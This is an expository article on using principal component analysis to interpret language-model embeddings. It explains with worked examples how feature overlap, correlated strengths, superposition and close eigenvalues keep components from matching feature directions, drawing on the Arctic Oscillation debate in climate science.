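# Principal Components and Semantic Features in Embedding Spaces

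## Embeddings, feature directions and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for finding the directions in which data points vary most. Karl Pearson devised it in 1901, and Harold Hotelling independently developed and named it in the 1930s. Researchers who study language models apply it to embeddings, the vectors of numbers a model uses to represent words and texts, and often interpret the resulting directions as concepts the model has learned. Whether this interpretation is sound depends on how models store properties such as gender or tense, and on what PCA computes.

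*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, mentions that Jeffrey Elman applied PCA in 1991 to the internal states of a small recurrent network, to follow their path as the network read a sentence word by word. *SEMASIA* (2026) places such work in a long tradition that runs from latent semantic analysis, which factorises tables of word counts, to studies of transformers in which a few components appear to isolate part of speech, sentiment or topic.

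### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of d numbers, or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space. Older systems such as GloVe give every word one fixed embedding. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, starts with a fixed embedding for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer then adds its output to that vector, so halfway through the network the vector for "bank" depends on whether the sentence is about money or rivers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use "embedding" for both the input vectors and these internal activations, which is convenient because the mathematics is the same.

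Reading the d numbers one at a time rarely shows what the vector represents. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation singles out individual coordinates in the running vector of a transformer. One could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged. If such a space represents a property, the property may well lie along a direction that involves every coordinate.

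### The linear representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence for such directions comes from word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found regularities of this kind:

emb(king) − emb(queen) ≈ emb(man) − emb(woman)

The vector from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen". If that vector recurs across many pairs, it defines a feature direction, which is a direction in embedding space along which one property changes, in this case gender. Adding the male-to-female vector to "king" should then give a vector close to "queen".

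How widely this holds depends on which words are tested. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test ("a is to b as c is to what?") but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark with a wider range of relations.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such examples. In its strong form, it holds that a network represents every property it uses as a direction. An embedding h(x) of an input x is then approximately a sum,

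h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a feature direction and each α is the strength of that feature in x. To estimate a strength, researchers project the embedding onto the direction, that is, they compute the dot product of φ and h(x). The weak form claims only that some properties work this way.

Researchers have several reasons to take the idea seriously. Besides the word pairs, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates. The weights give an estimate of the feature direction. Evidence also comes from intervention. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge. Lee and colleagues also describe theoretical analyses in which the standard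 training objective of language models promotes linear structure in the last layer. However, experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

The strong form, that every feature is a direction, is probably false. Some models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form, that some features are directions, survives this but is hard to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and data set. A network trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes trained on its internal states to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone"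 reached 99%. The network did represent the board linearly, but using features that the experimenters had not tried at first.

Lee and colleagues also separate two questions that researchers tend to merge: whether a linear rule can recover a property from the embedding, and whether the rest of the network uses that property to produce the output. A successful probe resolves only the first. Barez and colleagues go further and include causal relevance in their definition of a feature.

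### Principal components, worked through on four words

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, reduces the method to a short recipe. Arrange the n embeddings as a table, subtract the mean from each column, and compute the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. That matrix, C, is a d × d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. With the centred embeddings as the rows of an n × d matrix X,

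C = (1/n) XᵀX

The variance of the data along any unit vector w is wᵀCw. PCA looks for the w that makes this number as large as possible. At the maximum, w satisfies

Cw = λw

which is to say that C stretches w without turning it. A vector with this property is an eigenvector of C, and the factor λ, its eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along it. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on until the dimensions run out.

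Software usually computes principal components with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factorises any matrix X as UΣVᵀ. U and V have perpendicular unit columns, and Σ holds non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal. For centred data, the columns of V (the right singular vectors) are the principal components, and each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is the corresponding squared singular value divided by n. The SVD also applies to matrices that are not data sets, such as a model's weights.

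Four invented two-dimensional embeddings illustrate all of this. The scores in the table are each word's coordinates along the two components.

| Word | Embedding | After centring | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | (8, 7) | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 |
| queen | (6, 3) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| man | (4, 5) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |
| woman | (2, 1) | (−3, −3) | −4.24 | 0 |

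The mean is (5, 4). Each centred coordinate has variance (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and their covariance is (9 − 1 − 1 + 9)/4 = 4, so C has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The eigenvectors are therefore the two diagonals of the plane, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. The first component carries 90% of the total variance. (The singular values of the centred table are 6 and 2, and 36/4 = 9 and 4/4 = 1, as they should be.)

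The embeddings have perfect linear structure. King minus queen and man minus woman both equal (2, 4), the gender direction. King minus man and queen minus woman both equal (4, 2), the royalty direction. Neither principal component matches either direction. The first runs from "woman" to "king" and gives "queen" and "man" the same value. Up to length, it is the sum of the gender and royalty vectors, and the second component is their difference.

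### What PCA guarantees

That calculation is correct, and PCA is designed to produce this kind of efficient summary. If we keep only the first k scores of each embedding and rebuild the embedding from them, the average squared error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, and no other choice of k directions gives a smaller error. In the example, keeping only the first component, which mixes gender and royalty, leaves a reconstruction error of 1. Keeping only the gender direction or only the royalty direction would leave an error of 1.8.

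PCA also makes the scores on different components uncorrelated, which is why Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as a way of creating new uncorrelated variables. Uncorrelated scores can still be dependent. In the table, the two columns of scores have a correlation of exactly zero, but if a word scores 0 on component 1, it doesn't score 0 on component 2.

The components are always at right angles because the method requires it, so the right angles are not a finding about the data. Shlens calls this constraint a simplification that lets linear algebra solve the problem. The gender and royalty directions in the example meet at about 37 degrees, so no pair of perpendicular axes could match both.

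C is calculated only from the embeddings that the researcher collected, without regard to what they mean or how the model uses them. It would be the same even if the later layers of the network ignored the first component entirely. Collecting embeddings from other texts would usually change C, even with the same model. For example, the embeddings of a word list full of male and female pairs will tend to vary much more along the gender direction than those of a list of chemical elements.

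Inferring meaning from variance requires the extra assumption that large variances have important structure. Shlens states this assumption openly and calls it strong and sometimes incorrect. One of his examples is a person riding a Ferris wheel, whose position depends on a single angle that PCA cannot recover because the path is a circle. The days of the week would pose the same difficulty.

### Alignment, and three claims that are easy to confuse

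The usual measure of agreement between a component v and a feature direction φ is the cosine of the angle between them, called alignment:

alignment = |v · φ| / (‖v‖ ‖φ‖)

The alignment is an absolute value because if v is a principal component, so is −v. An alignment of 1 means the feature direction and the component lie on the same line, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In the example, gender has an alignment of 0.95 with the first component and 0.32 with the second.

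The number of dimensions affects how to interpret such figures. Lee and colleagues point out that even random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. The typical cosine between two of them is about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. An alignment of 0.3 in such a space is far above that level, but it means that only 9% of the feature direction lies along the component, since that share is the square of the cosine. The researcher also has to estimate φ, from word pairs or from a probe, and any error in that estimate carries over to the alignment.

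When someone writes that principal components "capture" a feature, the sentence can mean at least three things.

It can mean that the feature lies in the top-k span, the set of all linear combinations of the first k components. The test adds up the squared alignments of φ with those k components. The total is 1 if the feature lies entirely in the span. For a random direction it averages k/d, or about 2.4% for 100 components out of 4,096. Lying in the span does not show whether the feature aligns with any individual component, since rotating the axes within the span leaves the span unchanged.

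A stronger reading is that the feature is one component, so its alignment with that component is close to 1 and its alignments with the rest are close to 0. Any feature that coincides with one of the first k components lies in their span, but the converse fails because a feature in the span may be spread over dozens of components.

The third reading is the converse claim that the component is one feature, with scores that reflect that property and no other. High alignment does not establish this. In the four-word example, gender and royalty both have an alignment of 0.95 with the first component, which many readers would accept as a match for either one. Correlating scores with labels doesn't separate them either, since the first component's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with both properties. A researcher who had labelled the words only by gender would have found a "gender component"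 and had no reason to doubt it. To show that a component is one feature, a researcher must rule out the other properties that might share it, and nobody has a complete list of those. This claim is therefore the hardest of the three to support, and anyone who calls a component "the sentiment component" is making it.

### Why researchers use it anyway

PCA takes little computation because it requires only one standard matrix decomposition. Barez and colleagues call it fast, stable and scalable, though they criticise its reliance on variance and orthogonality. It also needs no labels, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) presents it as a classic case of unsupervised learning. A principal component may therefore draw attention to a property that nobody thought to label, which a probe could not find.

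*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) recommends PCA as a transparent baseline for more elaborate methods and notes that the leading components often correspond to meaningful contrasts. In one study, the first principal component of embeddings from a GPT-style model correlated with human judgements of well-being, although the model had no training on that task.

The last attraction of PCA is that its results are repeatable. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break embeddings into many features, require choices about size and sparsity, and their results can vary with the random starting point. PCA on centred data has no such settings. Two people who run it on the same embeddings get the same components, apart from sign, if the eigenvalues are distinct. If two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular axes in the corresponding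 plane are equally valid, and the software's choice of axes is arbitrary.

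## Why exact principal components can miss the features

Even exact principal components match the feature directions only under fairly strict conditions. If a researcher had unlimited embeddings and could compute their covariance matrix exactly, there would be no sampling noise, which can mix components in smaller data sets. Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009) make this assumption in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, a review of how climate scientists use PCA, to isolate problems with the method itself.

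### The covariance of a sum of features

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a centred embedding is the sum

h = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ

where each feature direction φ has length 1 and each strength α has mean zero. Let σᵢ² be the variance of αᵢ. If the strengths are uncorrelated, the products of different strengths average to zero, and the covariance matrix is

C = σ₁²φ₁φ₁ᵀ + σ₂²φ₂φ₂ᵀ + … + σₙ²φₙφₙᵀ

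To find out whether φ₁ is a principal component, multiply it by C:

Cφ₁ = σ₁²φ₁ + σ₂²(φ₂ · φ₁)φ₂ + … + σₙ²(φₙ · φ₁)φₙ

For φ₁ to be an eigenvector, Cφ₁ has to be a multiple of φ₁. If all the feature directions are perpendicular, the dot products between φ₁ and the other directions are zero, which leaves Cφ₁ = σ₁²φ₁. So φ₁ is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the feature's strength. The same is true of the other features.

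The variances also have to differ, because the choice of axes is arbitrary when eigenvalues are equal. If the features have perpendicular directions, uncorrelated strengths and distinct variances, the principal components align with them exactly.

### Overlapping features

Two features overlap if their directions are not perpendicular. The extra terms in Cφ₁ then no longer all vanish individually. Much of the work on this case comes from climate science, where PCA is called empirical orthogonal functions. Fulton and Hegerl (2021), in *Testing Methods of Pattern Extraction for Climate Data Using Synthetic Modes*, list the ways a true pattern can still be an eigenvector when strengths are uncorrelated: it is the only pattern, it is perpendicular to all the others, or the extra terms happen to add up to a multiple of it. They regard the last as an extreme coincidence.

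If the feature directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, a feature that overlaps with even one other feature cannot be a principal component. This includes the first component. Fulton and Hegerl emphasize this because many researchers trust the first component and expect the requirement that components be at right angles to distort only the later ones.

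A small example shows the size of the effect. Ambaum, Hoskins and Stephenson (2001), in *Arctic Oscillation or North Atlantic Oscillation?*, took two independent variables x and z, each with variance 1, and a third variable y = −x − z. As a three-dimensional embedding this is

(x, y, z) = x(1, −1, 0) + z(0, −1, 1)

There are two features, with directions (1, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each vector has length √2 and their dot product is 1, so the cosine between them is 1/2 and the angle is 60 degrees. The covariance matrix has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −2, 1) gives (3, −6, 3), and multiplying it by (−1, 0, 1) gives (−1, 0, 1) again. These two vectors are therefore the principal components, with eigenvalues 3 and 1, or 75% and 25% of the variance. (The remaining eigenvalue is zero because x, y and z always sum to zero.)

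The first component lies 30 degrees from each feature. It gives x and z equal weights of the same sign, which looks like evidence that they rise and fall together, though they are independent.

This component has three times the variance of the next one only because the two feature directions overlap. The features themselves have equal variance, so the gap between the eigenvalues is not a reason to trust the component. When two uncorrelated features have equal variance σ² and their directions have a positive cosine c, the eigenvalues are σ²(1 + c) and σ²(1 − c), and the components are the sum and the difference of the feature directions. For gender and royalty in the earlier four-word example, σ² is 5 and c is 0.8, so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1.

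| Angle between the features | Cosine | Variance on component 1 | Angle from component 1 to each feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84° | 0.1 | 55% | 42° |
| 60° | 0.5 | 75% | 30° |
| 37° | 0.8 | 90% | 18° |
| 26° | 0.9 | 95% | 13° |

The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because features that are almost perpendicular still produce a component 42 degrees from both. When the variances are equal, even a slight overlap determines the component's direction. Further down the table, the component gets closer to both features at once, rather than aligning with just one.

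When two features have unequal variances, the first principal component lies closer to the stronger one. If the features are 60 degrees apart and one has eight times the variance of the other, the first component is only about 3 degrees from the stronger feature. The second component has to be perpendicular to the first, so it is about 33 degrees from the weaker feature. Increasing the stronger feature's variance further cannot reduce that angle below 30 degrees.

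Fulton and Hegerl tested how well PCA and other methods recover known patterns, both as maps and over time, from artificial climate data. Each of their 30 basic data sets combined eight patterns of equal variance with a little noise, over 14,400 time points. They compared each method's scores with those of randomly drawn maps. Only 27% of the PCA patterns scored above the 95th percentile of the random maps, compared with 98% for slow feature analysis and 87% for dynamic mode decomposition, two methods that use the order of observations in time.

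Increasing the data from 20 years of monthly records to 2,000 years raised the median scores by only 7–30%. Equal variances make this test hard for PCA, though. When one pattern had at least about eight times the variance of the others, PCA recovered that pattern nearly as well as the other methods did, but it still did worse on the rest, as the geometry predicts.

### Correlated strengths

Principal components can also miss perpendicular features if the features' strengths are correlated. For example, a model might represent "French" and "formal" along perpendicular directions, but if the French texts in a collection are mostly official letters, the two strengths will tend to rise together.

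Let ρ be their correlation, and use φ₁ and φ₂ as the axes of the plane. C then has rows (σ₁², ρσ₁σ₂) and (ρσ₁σ₂, σ₂²). The variance along a direction at angle θ from φ₁ is

V(θ) = σ₁² cos²θ + σ₂² sin²θ + 2ρσ₁σ₂ sin θ cos θ

The first component is the direction where V is largest, so its derivative there is zero:

(σ₂² − σ₁²) sin 2θ + 2ρσ₁σ₂ cos 2θ = 0

Rearranging gives

tan 2θ = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

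Pearson (1901) used this formula in *On Lines and Planes of Closest Fit to Systems of Points*, the paper that introduced PCA, to find the slope of the best-fitting line through a cloud of points.

How far a given correlation turns the component away from the feature depends on the denominator, which is the difference between the variances. Most researchers would call a correlation of ρ = 0.1 negligible. With variances of 4 and 1, tan 2θ is 0.4/3 and this correlation turns the component by about 4 degrees. With variances of 1.00 and 0.96, tan 2θ is about 4.9 and the component turns by about 39 degrees. If the variances are equal, any nonzero correlation turns it by 45 degrees. If the variances are equal and the correlation is zero, the fraction becomes 0/0 and there is no best direction. Pearson also noted this failure, in which the cloud of points is a sphere and every plane through its centre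 fits equally well.

A researcher cannot detect this problem from the eigenvalues either. In the 39-degree case they are 1.08 and 0.88, a gap of 0.20, although the variances of the features differ by only 0.04. The angle depends on that smaller difference, which the researcher cannot measure without already knowing the features.

Such a correlation may come from the choice of texts. If so, the researcher could remove it by adding informal French messages and formal English letters until ρ is zero.

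Overlap and correlation between features can also produce identical PCA results. If the eigenvalues in a plane are 3 and 1, the data could contain two uncorrelated features of variance 2 at an angle of 60 degrees, as in the example from Ambaum and colleagues. The data could also contain two perpendicular features of variance 2 whose strengths have a correlation of 0.5, or two perpendicular, uncorrelated features with variances 3 and 1, which PCA would recover perfectly. With suitable orientations, all three cases have the same covariance matrix, and PCA returns the same components because it uses only that matrix.

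If the strengths follow a Gaussian distribution, no other statistic of the embeddings can separate these cases, because the covariance matrix determines the entire centred distribution. Other distributions contain information beyond the covariance, which methods such as independent component analysis try to use.

### More features than dimensions

A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so PCA cannot provide separate components for more than d features. A model might still represent more than d features by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers call this superposition. The features interfere with one another slightly, but the interference may be tolerable if only a few are active at a time.

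The simplest case is three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with uncorrelated strengths of variance 1. The three terms of C sum to 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the variance is 1.5 in every direction. PCA therefore can't identify the feature directions, and the software will return two arbitrary axes even though there are three features.

In larger spaces it helps to do some accounting. With uncorrelated strengths, the eigenvalue of a component v is

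λ = σ₁²(φ₁ · v)² + σ₂²(φ₂ · v)² + … + σₙ²(φₙ · v)²

and a feature can contribute at most its own variance to this sum. Suppose 40,960 features, each with variance 1, share 4,096 dimensions. The total variance is 40,960, so the average eigenvalue is 10. Even if a feature coincided exactly with a component of average size, it would supply only a tenth of that component's variance. The other nine tenths would come from features that overlap with it.

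Under superposition, a principal component can coincide exactly with a feature direction, because the feature directions are no longer linearly independent. For instance, φ₁ stays an eigenvector if two other features of equal variance lie in the same plane, 60 degrees to either side of it. The component's alignment with φ₁ is then 1, but its scores are α₁ + ½α₂ + ½α₃, so they don't measure that feature alone.

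These figures assume that the features have similar variances. That may not be true in real models, because networks can give very different variances to equally necessary features. A few features with exceptionally large variance could still each nearly match a single principal component, while thousands of weaker features are mixed together in the remaining components.

### The dispute over the Arctic Oscillation

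Climate scientists have studied this problem most fully, in a debate over one component. Each of their data points is a map of air pressure for one month, and a component is a pattern on that map. The counterpart of a feature is a physical mode, a pattern that one mechanism in the atmosphere produces.

In 1998 David Thompson and John Wallace described the first component of Northern Hemisphere sea-level pressure. In this pattern, pressure over the Arctic moves opposite to pressure in a surrounding ring, which has centres over the Atlantic and the Pacific. They named it the Arctic Oscillation and proposed that it was a single mode encircling the pole. Deser (2000) found only weak correlations between the Atlantic and Pacific parts of the ring over the previous 50 years. The component also had a correlation of 0.95 with the North Atlantic Oscillation, an older pattern with no Pacific centre.

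Ambaum and colleagues devised their three-variable example to explain how this could happen, with x representing pressure over the Atlantic, y over the Arctic and z over the Pacific. They then analysed the hemisphere's pressure in 76 winter months from 1979 to 1997. The first component explained 25% of the variance and the second 14%, far enough apart that sampling error was unlikely to have mixed them. Yet the correlation between the Azores and the Pacific centre was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. When they applied PCA to only the Azores, Iceland and the Pacific centre, the first component had weights of 0.38, −0.86 and 0.33, close to the pattern (1, −2, 1) of the invented example.

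They also repeated the analysis on other measurements, because a real mode should show up in winds and temperatures as well as pressure. The hemisphere-wide pattern did not show up consistently. The first component of the air flow at a height of about 1.5 kilometres was a Pacific pattern, and the Atlantic pattern came second. When they restricted the map to Europe and the Atlantic, the first components of pressure, air flow, wind and temperature all agreed, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. Ambaum and colleagues concluded that the regional patterns were better candidates for physical modes, although they did not rule out a mechanism acting all the way round the pole.

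In *The Pacific Center of Action of the Northern Hemisphere Annular Mode*, Wallace and Thompson (2002) defended the component. They argued that pressure over the Arctic tends to move opposite to pressure over both oceans, so pressure over the two oceans should rise and fall together unless something cancels the effect. A second mode, in which pressure rises over one ocean and falls over the other, could cancel it, and the second component looks like such a mode. After they removed that component from the data, the correlation between the Atlantic and Pacific centres went from slightly negative to 0.64.

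That number is weaker evidence than it appears. Removing the second component from the three-variable example leaves only multiples of (1, −2, 1), so x and z become perfectly correlated, although they are independent by construction. Real pressure maps have many more components, so removing one doesn't guarantee a correlation, but it still biases the result in that direction. Wallace and Thompson themselves report that the link between the oceans is weaker if one defines the second mode more locally.

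Their comment on the three-variable example is harder to answer. They say it is equally valid to describe the example as two independent regional patterns or as one hemispheric pattern plus a seesaw between the oceans. As far as the covariance matrix goes, they are right. Ambaum and colleagues knew that x and z were the separate causes only because they had set up the example that way.

Monahan and colleagues, including Ambaum, later extended the criticism to PCA in general. They accept that a component may correspond to a physical mode, but argue that we cannot assume it does without evidence from outside the analysis. One of their examples is a jet of wind whose strength and position vary independently. If only the strength varies, the sole component is a single peak, while if only the position varies, the first two components have two and three lobes. The single peak and the three-lobed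 pattern are not orthogonal, so they cannot both be components when strength and position vary together. If the shifts in position are fairly large, the first component is the two-lobed pattern and the second is a blend of the other two. Even the two-lobed component, which looks like pure movement, has scores proportional to the jet's strength multiplied by its displacement.

The pattern in the principal components can also come from the boundaries of the data. If a quantity has the same statistics everywhere along a line, and each point is correlated with its neighbours, the principal components are sine waves. The longest wave comes first, and its length depends on how much of the line the researcher chose to study.

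## How close eigenvalues let noise mix components

Researchers estimate the covariance matrix from a finite set of embeddings, and other texts would give a slightly different estimate. A component whose eigenvalue is far from the others barely changes direction between estimates. But if two eigenvalues are close together, a small error in the covariance matrix can rotate both components a long way, so that each becomes a mixture of the true ones.

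### Exact ties

Suppose two components, v₁ and v₂, have the same eigenvalue λ. Let V be the d × 2 matrix with v₁ and v₂ as its columns. Their joint contribution to C is

λv₁v₁ᵀ + λv₂v₂ᵀ = V(λI)Vᵀ

where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. A rotation R followed by its inverse Rᵀ leaves everything where it was, so we can replace I with RRᵀ:

V(λI)Vᵀ = λ(VR)(VR)ᵀ

The columns of VR are v₁ and v₂ rotated within their plane. They are still perpendicular, still have length 1, and give the same covariance matrix, so every such pair is an equally valid choice of eigenvectors. Singular vectors with equal singular values can be rotated in the same way. This argument entered interpretability research through a discussion of GPT-2's weight matrices.

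The data do determine the plane itself. Pinto and Dias (2026), in *Claim-Specific Admissibility of PCA Biplot Interpretations*, express this with the projector P = VVᵀ, which sends each embedding to the nearest point in the plane and stays the same when V is replaced with VR. If λ₁ > λ₂ = λ₃ > λ₄, components 1 and 4 are well defined, while components 2 and 3 are only an arbitrary pair of axes in a well-defined plane.

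Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe meaningful components that have equal eigenvalues. They studied words in a hierarchy (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird, fish) and assumed that how often two words occur together depends only on their distance in the hierarchy. This makes the plant and animal branches interchangeable, so the contrast between flowers and trees has exactly the same eigenvalue as the contrast between birds and fish. These contrasts are components 3 and 4. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, one of the new components has flowers and birds at one end and trees and fish at the other. A researcher might well look for a concept that flowers and birds share, although the grouping comes only from the choice of axes. Nava and Wyart plot one direction from this plane, for word embeddings and for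 vectors from the language model Gemma 2B, and state that they selected it.

Some models place the days of the week on a circle. If the days were evenly spaced, their variance would be the same in every direction in the circle's plane, so two eigenvalues would again be equal. Gille's lecture notes on ocean data, *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, describe the same effect for travelling waves, where PCA divides the energy equally between two components.

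### Near ties

Sampling noise almost always breaks an exact tie between eigenvalues. The software then returns two ranked components with slightly different eigenvalues, which look just like two real, distinct components.

To see how much the noise matters, let Ĉ be the covariance matrix of a sample of n embeddings, and write its i-th component as the true one plus small amounts of the others:

v̂ᵢ ≈ vᵢ + the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over all j ≠ i

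Also let eᵢⱼ = vⱼᵀĈvᵢ. This is the covariance, within the sample, between the scores on the true components i and j. In the whole population it is zero, but in a sample it usually lies a little to one side. Now take the dot product of vⱼ with both sides of the eigenvector equation Ĉv̂ᵢ = λ̂ᵢv̂ᵢ. After we drop products of small quantities, this leaves

eᵢⱼ + λⱼaᵢⱼ = λᵢaᵢⱼ

and therefore

aᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / (λᵢ − λⱼ)

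Noise mixes component j into component i in proportion to 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ). For Gaussian data, eᵢⱼ has a standard deviation of √(λᵢλⱼ/n), so the mixing coefficient has a standard deviation of

√(λᵢλⱼ/n) / |λᵢ − λⱼ|

The table applies this to a few pairs of eigenvalues. The angle is the one whose tangent equals the coefficient.

| Eigenvalues | Embeddings | Typical mixing coefficient | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
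| 1.10 and 0.50 | 400 | 0.06 | 3.5° |
| 1.10 and 1.00 | 400 | 0.52 | 28° |
| 1.10 and 1.00 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 6° |
| 1.01 and 1.00 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 6° |

With 400 embeddings, the same first component is either well estimated or badly mixed with the second, depending on how close the second eigenvalue is to the first. More data reduces the mixing only slowly, so a gap one tenth as wide requires a hundred times as many embeddings for the same accuracy.

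The formula assumes small coefficients, and 0.52 is too large for it. Sampling error in the eigenvalues also matters in this case. With 400 embeddings, the difference between the two sample variances has a standard deviation of about 0.105, slightly more than the true gap of 0.10. So in about one sample in six, the second true component has more variance in the sample than the first, and the leading sample component lies closer to the second.

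The geometry is the same as with correlated strengths, except that here the correlation arises by chance. In a sample of size n, two uncorrelated scores typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, or 0.05 for n = 400.

The standard deviation above holds if the scores on the two components are independent, but in embeddings they may not be. If some tokens have large scores on many components at once, eᵢⱼ varies more from sample to sample and the components mix more than the table shows.

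### North's rule of thumb

In 1982 Gerald North and colleagues gave climate scientists a quick check for this problem, and it is still the standard one. The sampling error of an eigenvalue is about

δλ = λ√(2/N)

where N is the number of independent observations. If the gap to the next eigenvalue is no larger than this error, the components are probably mixed. Eigenvalues whose error ranges overlap form an "effective multiplet", which researchers should keep or discard as a whole. For eigenvalues of 1.10 and 1.00 and 400 embeddings, the errors are 0.078 and 0.071, so the ranges overlap. With 10,000 embeddings, the errors fall to 0.016 and 0.014 and the pair passes.

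North and colleagues did not explicitly estimate the error in the component itself. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005) did so in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, using the mixing formula above. They write it in terms of the ratio r = λⱼ/λᵢ, as √r/((1 − r)√N), so the error depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues and the sample size. They also found that when the first two eigenvalues barely pass North's test, meaning their error ranges only just fail to overlap, the expected correlation between the estimated and true first components is about 0.94, or an angle of about 20 degrees. A component can therefore pass the test and still contain a noticeable share of its neighbour.

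Noise mixes each component with all the others, and the effects add up. A component in the middle of the list has close eigenvalues on both sides, so it tends to be less reliable than the first, even when the gaps between eigenvalues are equally wide.

Quadrelli and colleagues applied the formula to monthly winter maps of the Northern Hemisphere from 1958 to 1999. For sea-level pressure, mixing with the second component rotates the first, the Arctic Oscillation, by about 8 degrees. The Arctic Oscillation's disputed Pacific centre was the part most sensitive to sampling. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which has about half the atmosphere's mass above it, the eigenvalues are closer together and the error is almost twice as large. Reducing this error to that for sea-level pressure would take about three times as many months of data.

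A pass is also weaker evidence than it appears because researchers have to use sample eigenvalues, which sampling noise pushes apart. Quadrelli and colleagues note that the largest eigenvalues tend to come out too large and the smallest too small. Two Gaussian components with exactly equal eigenvalues will still pass about 37% of the time, whatever the sample size, because their error ranges don't overlap. Gille presents δλ as a 95% confidence limit, but in the expansion by Quadrelli and colleagues it is one standard deviation. Doubling the width of the error ranges is safer, since only about 2% of exact ties then pass.

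Heavy-tailed scores increase the error further. The general formula is λ√((2 + κ)/N), where κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian. If a feature is absent from most texts and strong in a few, κ may well be 6 or more, and a κ of 6 makes the error twice North's figure.

### Why a mixed block can be stable as a whole

A result that Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970 limits how far any error in the covariance matrix can turn a component. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that depends only on the gaps between the true eigenvalues. If θ is the angle between the true component v and the estimated one v̂, then

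sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / gap

Here the gap is the distance from λ to the nearest other eigenvalue, and ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest error in the variance along any direction.

For a single component, the proof finds upper and lower bounds on the length of Cv̂ − λv̂, which would be zero if v̂ were exactly right. Replacing C with Ĉ changes this vector by at most ‖Ĉ − C‖, and replacing λ with λ̂ changes it by at most the same amount, because no eigenvalue can move further than that. Both replacements together give Ĉv̂ − λ̂v̂, which is zero, so the original length is at most 2‖Ĉ − C‖. The part of v̂ along any other component vⱼ appears in Cv̂ − λv̂ multiplied by λⱼ − λ, whose absolute value is at least the gap. The length is therefore at least sin θ times the gap, and combining the two bounds gives the inequality.

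The same reasoning applies to a block of several components, with the angle between two subspaces replacing the angle between two vectors. If the columns of V are the true components of the block and the columns of V̂ are the estimated ones, the singular values of V̂ᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The largest principal angle is the farthest that any direction in one subspace can be from the other subspace.

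For a block, the gap in the inequality is the distance to the nearest eigenvalue outside the block, so gaps inside the block don't affect the bound. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1.10, 1.00 and 0.50, and ‖Ĉ − C‖ is 0.05. For the first component, the gap is 0.10 and the bound on sin θ is 1, which allows any angle. For the plane of the first two components, the gap is 0.50 and the bound is 0.2, which limits the angle to about 12 degrees.

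The mixing formula explains why. With 400 embeddings, the first two components typically mix with each other by 28 degrees, but this only turns them within their plane. The plane tilts only when one of them mixes with the third component, and those mixing angles are typically 3.5 and 4 degrees. Yu and colleagues also show that some rotation of the estimated components within the block brings them close to the true ones, although we can't determine that rotation from the sample.

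The bound covers the worst possible error, so the actual angle is often much smaller. It is useful here mainly for identifying which gaps matter. The top-k span is reliable only if there is a clear gap between λₖ and λₖ₊₁. A cut-off such as k = 10, which researchers often choose for convenience, may fall between two components with nearly equal eigenvalues and make the span itself unstable.

### Mode swapping in climate models

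Climate scientists can observe the effect directly by running the same model of the atmosphere dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions. The physics is identical in every run, so differences between the components come from chance variation in the simulated weather. A common result is mode swapping, in which a known pattern is the second component in one run and the third in another.

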